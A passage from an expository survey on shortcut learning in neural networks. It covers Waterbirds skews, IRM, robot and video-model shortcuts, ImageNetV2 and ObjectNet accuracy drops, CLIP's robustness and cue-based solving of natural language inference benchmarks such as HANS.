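A classifier that uses shape alone needs $w=2$. But $w=0.8$ and $v=0.6$ also satisfy both conditions, and this weight vector has length $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2}=1$, half that of the shape-only one. This is the max-margin solution, and it gets every training image right. If the hard waterbird with a shape score of 0.5 appears on land, its total score is $0.8\times0.5-0.6=-0.2$, and the classifier calls it a landbird.

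Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. The background handles the many ordinary images cheaply, which leaves shape with only the few exceptions to handle. They prove bounds on the background weight that depend on the ratio $r$ between the weight length needed to classify the exceptions by shape and the length needed to classify everything by shape:

$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\; v\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

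In the example, $r=0.5/2=0.25$, so the bounds are 0 and 3, which are too far apart to be informative. When exceptions are very rare and $r$ is 0.01, $v$ must be at least 0.8. They also checked that the effect has a basis in real images. For handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the weights needed to separate the classes grew with the number of training images. They suspect this is because larger samples contain harder cases, but they do not prove it.

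The other cause is that training stops. Return to the case where every waterbird has $s=1$, and let a share $p$ of the birds be on their usual background. With small training steps, weights that start at zero and the loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is an example's score on the correct side, the equations can be solved exactly. After training time $t$,

$$w+v=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w-v=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

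With $p=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the weights develop as follows.

| Training time $t$ | Shape weight $w$ | Background weight $v$ | $v/w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

At the start all examples have the same loss, so the 95% whose background matches the bird outweigh the 5% whose background doesn't, and the background weight grows almost as fast as the shape weight. The background weight then levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx1.47$ and never shrinks. It matters less only because the shape weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic. At $t=100$, a waterbird on a land background three times as strong as any in training would score $3.83-3\times1.43=-0.46$ and be misclassified. At $t=10{,}000$ the classifier would get it right.

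Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew, and they isolated it in neural networks experimentally. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed, so the cue was uninformative overall. Then they duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged because they add no harder cases, but networks trained on the duplicated data still relied on the cue more than networks trained without the duplicates.

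The researchers also prove that, in these easy tasks, a linear classifier ignores the cue when both skews are absent, so it can fail only through one of the skews, though deep networks can fail in other ways too.

### Simple features and stray ones

Networks can also ignore the intended feature because it is harder to learn. Shah and colleagues showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with images that place a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly. When they randomised the digit in the test images, the networks' accuracy fell to about chance, although the photograph still predicted the label. Networks trained on Teney and colleagues' collages showed the same simplicity bias, repeatedly relying on the handwritten digit.

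The usual explanation is that training reduces the loss fastest by using simple features. Once those fit the data, the remaining loss is small, so the model learns little else. This probably explains some of the X-ray results too, since a metal token in a corner is easier to detect than faint clouding of the lungs.

A network may even learn features that don't predict the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this *Feature Contamination* in the paper of that name. Suppose photographs of waterbirds and landbirds have the same average brightness. In a linear classifier, waterbirds push the weight on brightness up and landbirds push it down by the same amount, so the weight stays near zero. But the units inside a nonlinear network often respond mainly to one class. If a unit is active only for waterbirds, only waterbirds change its weights, so nothing cancels their push on the brightness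 weight. The effect can go unnoticed until the test images are much darker than usual.

An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues fits this account, though they explain the result differently. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When every test image was green, accuracy dropped by at least about 20 points. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and a difference between the colour channels. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

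### Whether the network had learned the bird

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested whether a network that fails on waterbirds on land has learned what a waterbird looks like. They took an ordinarily trained network and froze everything except the last layer, a linear layer that weights the features computed by the earlier layers. They then retrained that layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common.

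Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy over the original mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background no longer helped as much. The frozen layers must already have contained the features needed to recognise the bird, but the last layer had given them too little weight compared with the background.

The skews are a natural explanation for this, because they describe how training sets the weights on features that are already available. But the network had first trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of birds, so it may not have learned the shapes from Waterbirds. Retraining also requires knowing which correlation to break and having examples that break it. A COVID-19 developer whose positive images all came from one source had no such examples.

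The experiment still matters for interpreting failures. A wrong answer about a duck on grass shows that the background influenced the output, but it does not show that the network lacked a usable representation of the duck.

### Looking for the feature that stays reliable

If nobody knows the cue in advance, another option is to compare several sources of data. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their method, IRM, assumes that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the cue is informative to different degrees. It splits the model into a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a part $w$ that turns them into an answer. With $R^e$ as the expected loss in environment $e$, the aim is

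$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition requires features for which one and the same $w$ is the best choice in every environment. As this is hard to compute, the practical version fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty for how much each environment would still gain by changing it:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big).$$

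Coloured MNIST, the set of red and green digits, shows why IRM can work. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, the shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour, because colour is more accurate than shape in both training environments. But the best log-odds to assign to a colour are $\ln 9\approx2.2$ in one training environment and $\ln 4\approx1.4$ in the other, so no single $w$ is best for both. For shape, they are $\ln 3\approx1.1$ in both. The model from ordinary training scored 17% in the test and the IRM model scored 67%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

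The advantage disappeared on a wider range of data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test with seven datasets and the same tuning effort for each method. None of the fourteen methods tested beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

Part of the reason is how developers choose settings such as $\lambda$. When the researchers chose them using data from the test environment, IRM averaged about 68% on Coloured MNIST and ordinary training 58%. When they used only data from the training environments, which is all developers have in real use, both got about 52%. Models that use colour score better on held-out data from the training environments, so choosing settings by that score favours those under which IRM has the least effect.

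Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the result may show only that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement on ordinary training, which still fails. Their analysis suggests that finding one may be difficult, because a method that corrects one skew may leave the other in place.

### Robots and video models in 2026

The same problem affects robots that follow spoken or written commands. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They trained each model on two simulated tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. During training, each task had its own camera angle. In the test, they paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

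Their shortcut rate is the share of these crossed trials in which the robot went for the bowl that matched the camera angle. They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing, which resembles the earlier adversarial method for X-rays. A small added classifier is trained to predict the task from the image features, while those features are adjusted to make the prediction harder. The table gives averages over three training runs at the largest difference in angle.

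| Model | Success, usual angle | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Success, crossed, after scrubbing | Shortcut rate after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |

Three of the models practically ignored the instruction when it conflicted with the camera angle. SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations but never took this shortcut, so the data alone do not determine whether a model learns one. However, SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of the crossed trials, which shows that avoiding the shortcut was not enough to do the task from an unexpected angle.

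Variants of SmolVLA built on a different vision-language model, or without its earlier training on robot movements, did take the shortcut in some runs. To see how it arose, Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at individual layers. In early layers, the image pulled the planned action towards the task that matched the camera angle. In later layers, the instruction corrected this in SmolVLA, but only weakly in π0.

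A simple classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the image features, so the cue had not been erased. Behaviour improved because the model relied on the cue less, as with the retrained last layer on Waterbirds. Scrubbing was not fully reliable, since one of the three π0.5 runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

The researchers also tested a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour was correlated with the side in training, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, and a variant with an older vision-language model had a rate of 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with the side, the rates rose to 27.5% and 100%, respectively. Scrubbing reduced both to zero. These figures come from one trained copy of each model, with 20 trials for each combination of cue and instruction.

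In video models, the accidental cue can be in the text. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a video-and-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on multiple-choice questions about short clips, after removing the questions it could reliably answer without the video. They then measured its accuracy with and without the video, on new questions of the same kind and on a different benchmark, Perception Test.

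| Questions | Further training | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Before | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Same kind as in training | After | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Before | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | After | 61.1% | 38.3% |

After training, the model could answer half of the familiar questions without the video. Filtering had removed only the regularities in the options' wording that the model could already use, and left the others in place. Six other models showed the same pattern, each gaining at least 20 points in text-only accuracy. The effect appeared with as few as 1,000 training questions.

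The evidence is weaker for Shin and colleagues' conclusion that, on Perception Test, the text replaced part of what the model had drawn from the video. Perception Test offers three options, so guessing would score about 33%, and the model began below that because the filter had removed questions it got right. Much of the rise to 38.3% could therefore be a return to chance. A text-only score also measures the model without the video, and the model may behave differently when the video is present.

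Their remedy provides a better test. They recorded the directions of internal activity that text alone produced in the original model, then prevented further training from changing how the model responded along them. Models trained this way gained nearly as much accuracy on the familiar questions as models trained in the ordinary way, but much less accuracy when given only the text. They also improved more on six benchmarks that were new to them. The text cue was therefore not necessary for most of the gain on familiar questions, and learning it seems to have made the models somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

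## ImageNet tested again on new photographs

The X-ray and waterbird tasks are narrow, and in each case researchers could point to a likely cue. ImageNet covers far more. Its training set has about 1.28 million photographs from the web, sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "throne", and networks are usually tested on another 50,000. In 2012 the network AlexNet classified 56.5% of the test photographs correctly. By 2018 the best networks classified 82.9% correctly, and the right class was among their top five choices for 96% of the photographs.

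By some measures, that was better than human performance. The comparison favors the networks because ImageNet includes distinctions that many people never learn, such as those between similar dog breeds. Still, the result encouraged the view that machines had nearly mastered object recognition.

### The same recipe, a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period. As in the original project, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. The researchers chose ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test set, and removed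 any wrong labels by hand. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. One suspect was the old test set itself, since developers had spent years choosing between models by their scores on the same 50,000 images. If they had merely tuned their models to those images, later models should have gained little on new ones. But across the models, accuracy on the two sets followed the line

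$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points. Each point gained on the old photographs came with slightly more than a point on the new ones, so the progress was real.

The remaining explanation is the photographs themselves. When Recht and colleagues built another test set from the images that workers picked most often, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Accuracy could therefore change by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs were chosen from the same website.

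They also sketched a model of how a line could arise. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

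Making every photograph harder by the same amount then lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$ by the same amount for every classifier. A drop of 0.34, chosen to fit the results below, reproduces them to within about one percentage point.

| Classifier | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the uniform drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |
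| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation. But if a method that predates deep learning lost accuracy in the same way as the best network of 2018, the loss is poor evidence of a shortcut specific to deep networks.

The new photographs were harder even though their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attribute this to noise in the measured frequencies, which they explain with coins. Suppose someone has a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones, and flips each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times, matching the rigged coins, but about half of their later flips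 will be tails.

With only about ten workers per image, some unclear photographs got a high selection frequency by luck. The Flickr candidates included more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so more of them ended up in the new test set. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

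So most of the drop came from photographs that were less clear examples of their class. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, so the less clear photographs seem to have hurt the networks more than people.

### Household objects at odd angles

People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, built a test set that avoided these habits. They paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, and a phone app randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of room, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera viewpoints. The researchers discarded about half of the images, often because a worker had photographed a picture on a screen. This left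 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

On those 113 classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The photographs were otherwise easy, with the objects mostly central and rarely hidden. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that people also find a small share of the angles and objects hard.

Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that many of the scenes contain several objects, so a network has to find the right one before naming it. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that isolating the object substantially reduced the drop in accuracy in his tests. Borji also questioned some of the labels, but Taori and colleagues note that he still found a substantial drop after allowing for those problems.

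The remaining drop comes from both kinds of shift that Ye and colleagues describe, diversity shift and correlation shift. An upside-down teapot is mostly a diversity shift, while a teapot in a bathroom may also break a correlation between teapots and kitchens. Shortcuts therefore may not explain all of the drop.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested which cues the networks used in a study published in 2019. They used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People usually named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet more often classified the images by texture. Networks trained on images with randomised textures relied more on shape and performed better on corrupted images, according to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025).

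Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The supposed texture also included colours and pieces of outline, and it covered more of the image than the shape did because it filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A network that follows texture when the two cues conflict might also manage without texture when they don't, so the test doesn't show that the network depends on texture.

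Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs of 16 kinds of object. They smoothed away fine surface detail, removed the colour, or cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. The twenty people tested saw each of their images for a fifth of a second. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and 83% with a shuffled three-by-three grid. With a six-by-six grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% of theirs.

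A network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on the six-by-six shuffle, because each square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. This fits the results, but squares only about 37 pixels wide would also break up coarse textures. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them, so the set may favour the cues such a network uses.

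With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%, so the weakness was not built into the design. Some other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images relied more on texture.

### Accuracy on the line

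The straight line that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one after a shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other, with both axes rescaled by $\Phi^{-1}$. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new photographs. For satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst-performing region, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but rarely off it.

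A model on the line can still fail badly after a shift. The line means only that ordinary accuracy predicts how badly.

Tumour detection is an exception. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in images of tissue and tested them on images from another hospital, which prepared and photographed its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same underspecification in their 50 copies of ResNet-50, but the accuracies there varied much less.

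Where there is a line, it provides a baseline for judging attempts to make models robust. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy after the shift, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. It is the model's vertical distance above the line.

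They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 predicts $1.11\times80-20.2=68.6\%$ for the first and $1.11\times90-20.2=79.7\%$ for the second. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of $+6.4$ points, and the second has $-3.7$. Someone choosing a classifier might still reasonably prefer the second, because it is slightly more accurate on the new photographs. Effective robustness shows whether a method improves accuracy on shifted data beyond what better ordinary accuracy would bring.

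Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that developers had designed or trained to be robust. Most of the robustness methods helped little on natural photographs. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, meaning that its accuracy on the shifted data was 2.1 points higher than expected from its accuracy on the original test set. Another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points less accurate than expected.

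### CLIP and the case for more varied data

The gains became much larger in 2021 with OpenAI's *CLIP*, which learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the image and different when it doesn't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" for each class and picks the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

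A small version of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet, well below the 75.9% scored by D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 44.1%, while the copies averaged 25.9%. The two teams may have prepared the images differently, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a more closely matched comparison, with a ResNet-101 whose training stopped when it reached CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. As the test images became less like ImageNet, the ResNet got much worse while CLIP stayed fairly accurate.

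To test whether CLIP's advantage came from captions, which could teach a network what an object is, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports that these models were roughly as robust as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs and far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP, so the advantage came from the range of images.

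This is good evidence that many of the earlier failures came from a lack of experience. The networks needed to see more of the world, as people do, rather than a new theory of objects or a very different design. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) even states that earlier work had shown human-level robustness to be possible with enough training data.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), however, found that outside natural shifts, such as those in ObjectNet, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that further training on ImageNet made CLIP models less robust, though still more robust than models trained only on ImageNet. Gerigk and colleagues' work with robots likewise showed that a model can pick up a new shortcut even after broad early training.

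### Removing the duplicates, then the drawings

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images may already contain whatever is supposed to be new in a test. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so outsiders could not check it for this. They could instead check LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size that other developers had used to train their own versions of CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For each drawing, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200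 million images. They then retrained CLIP from scratch.

The retrained CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% for a model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The retrained CLIP therefore still had an effective robustness of about 31 points, and near-duplicates explained only a small part of CLIP's success.

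But millions of other drawings remained. A network trained without the drawings most similar to the test's dogs could still have learned from drawings of cats how drawings relate to photographs. The follow-up by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or unclear cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images. They kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs, and compared CLIP models trained on equally large sets. The scores are averages over several test sets, from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.

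| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, but its accuracy on photographs did not fall. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the photograph-only model still scored only about 40% as well on most rendition tests as a model trained on the same number of random web images.

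The two experiments suggest that CLIP can often recognise a familiar object in a familiar style even without close examples of that combination, but does much worse when the whole style is new. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but largely in-distribution for one trained on the web. When the score on such a test rises with the size of the training set, the network may have learned a better rule, or the larger training set may include more images like those in the test. Only experiments that control the training data can distinguish between these explanations.

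Some of what the photograph-only model learned carried over to renditions, since it scored 17.8% on them and guessing would give less than 1%. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. If understanding what a dog looks like requires recognising one in a style never seen before, this model had little of that understanding. But most adults have seen thousands of drawings, so their ease with sketches is not a fair standard for a network that has seen almost none.

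The ObjectNet results are harder to interpret. On a group of photographic tests that included ObjectNet, the photograph-only model was as robust as CLIP models trained on the full mix, so CLIP's robustness on those tests did not depend on drawings. But the 57 million photographs presumably included many chairs seen from above and teapots lying on their sides. Testing whether CLIP can recognise an object from an angle it has never seen would require removing those photographs and training it again.

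## Language benchmarks that can be solved from word cues

Researchers have been able to measure how much of a language benchmark a model could solve from accidental cues, because a program can count every word in a sentence. Nobody can make a similar list of every cue in a photograph. Much of the research on these language cues uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model takes one sentence (the premise) as given and judges whether a second (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or is neutral to it.

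The instructions for one dataset used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with these hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment (it follows) |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) is a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. To create it, paid online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) was collected the same way, but with premises from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

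*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes one researcher's suggestion that solving natural language inference perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

### Guessing the label without the premise

The correct label for a hypothesis depends on its premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can contradict one premise and follow from another. A program that is given only the hypotheses should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI.

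Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses. It gave the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. Poliak and colleagues reached 69% and 55% with a neural network given only the hypotheses. On six of ten NLI datasets, their method was more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

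The cues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis they added a reason or a purpose, and for an entailed one they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". The example in the instructions may have encouraged this, because it contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". As with the cows on grass, the problem is how often certain features and labels occur together, and it can exist even when every label is correct.

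Gururangan and colleagues then tested three NLI systems trained on both the premise and the hypothesis. The best system answered correctly 88% of the MNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 64% of those it had got wrong. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues. The gap suggests some reliance, but the system must also have used the premise, because copying the classifier's answers would have scored 0% on the second group and random guessing about 33%.

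### HANS and three rules of thumb

Some cues depend on how the premise and hypothesis match. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found that when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 MNLI training pairs are labeled "entailment" and only 261 are not. A model could therefore do well in training with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works on a limited range of inputs. The paper proposes three such heuristics, each a special case of the one before.

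| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is | A pair on which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

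Their stress test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs built from templates. The heuristics give the right answer on half of them. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All four models tested were trained on MNLI and scored at least 93% where the heuristics were right. The last three columns show their accuracy where the heuristics were wrong.

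| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

DA ignores word order, so it could not distinguish who paid whom. The other three models could have. Online workers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76%. But they did equally well whether or not the right answer was entailment, so the heuristics do not explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

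BERT scored 0% on the simplest kind of pair, which swaps subject and object. For example, "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators." McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT was unable to tell subjects from objects, since it had done well on other tests that require this. They suspect that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use this ability. To check, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT then answered nearly all of HANS correctly.

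BERT might only have learned the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some kinds of pair left out of the training data. BERT got 100% of the subject–object swaps right without having trained on any. The extra training had removed one shortcut, but when the added passive sentences all had the same label, BERT learned another. It gave that label to the other passives too and scored 0% on them, whichever label it was.

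What BERT learned also depended partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies on MNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, occurring in a task with a clear right answer.

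BERT still fails this way if developers train it as before. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of about 10%, 1% and 5% on cases where the three heuristics give the wrong answer. Larger models had already done much better. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 100%, 73.5% and 80% on those cases with only an instruction and no NLI examples.

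ChatGLM3-6B, one of the weaker models tested, scored 0% on the non-entailment items for all three HANS heuristics after seeing a few examples. But it scored 100% where the answer was entailment, and only 36% on ordinary MNLI items, where guessing gives 33%. It was probably answering "entailment" to almost everything, which would produce the same HANS score as the heuristics even if it used none of them.

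### Removing the nouns

Another way to look for cues is to delete information that a reader would need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models and several smaller networks fine-tuned on the tasks in this way. For example, they removed all the nouns or shuffled the words of each sentence. Without nouns, the pair about the dogs and the stick becomes "Two are running through a" and "Some are running to catch a". A reader can no longer tell who is running or where, but part of the purpose clause typical of neutral hypotheses remains.

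To compare models that start from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each model keeps:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact sentences, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on altered ones and $c$ the score from guessing. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI when the nouns were gone. With three labels, guessing gives 33.3%, so

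$$R = 100\cdot\frac{72.8-33.3}{87.8-33.3} = 100\cdot\frac{39.5}{54.5}\approx 72.$$

RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over guessing.

They made the same comparison on ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a benchmark with fewer easy cues because its annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

| Model | MNLI, intact | $R$ without nouns | ANLI, intact | $R$ without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
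| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
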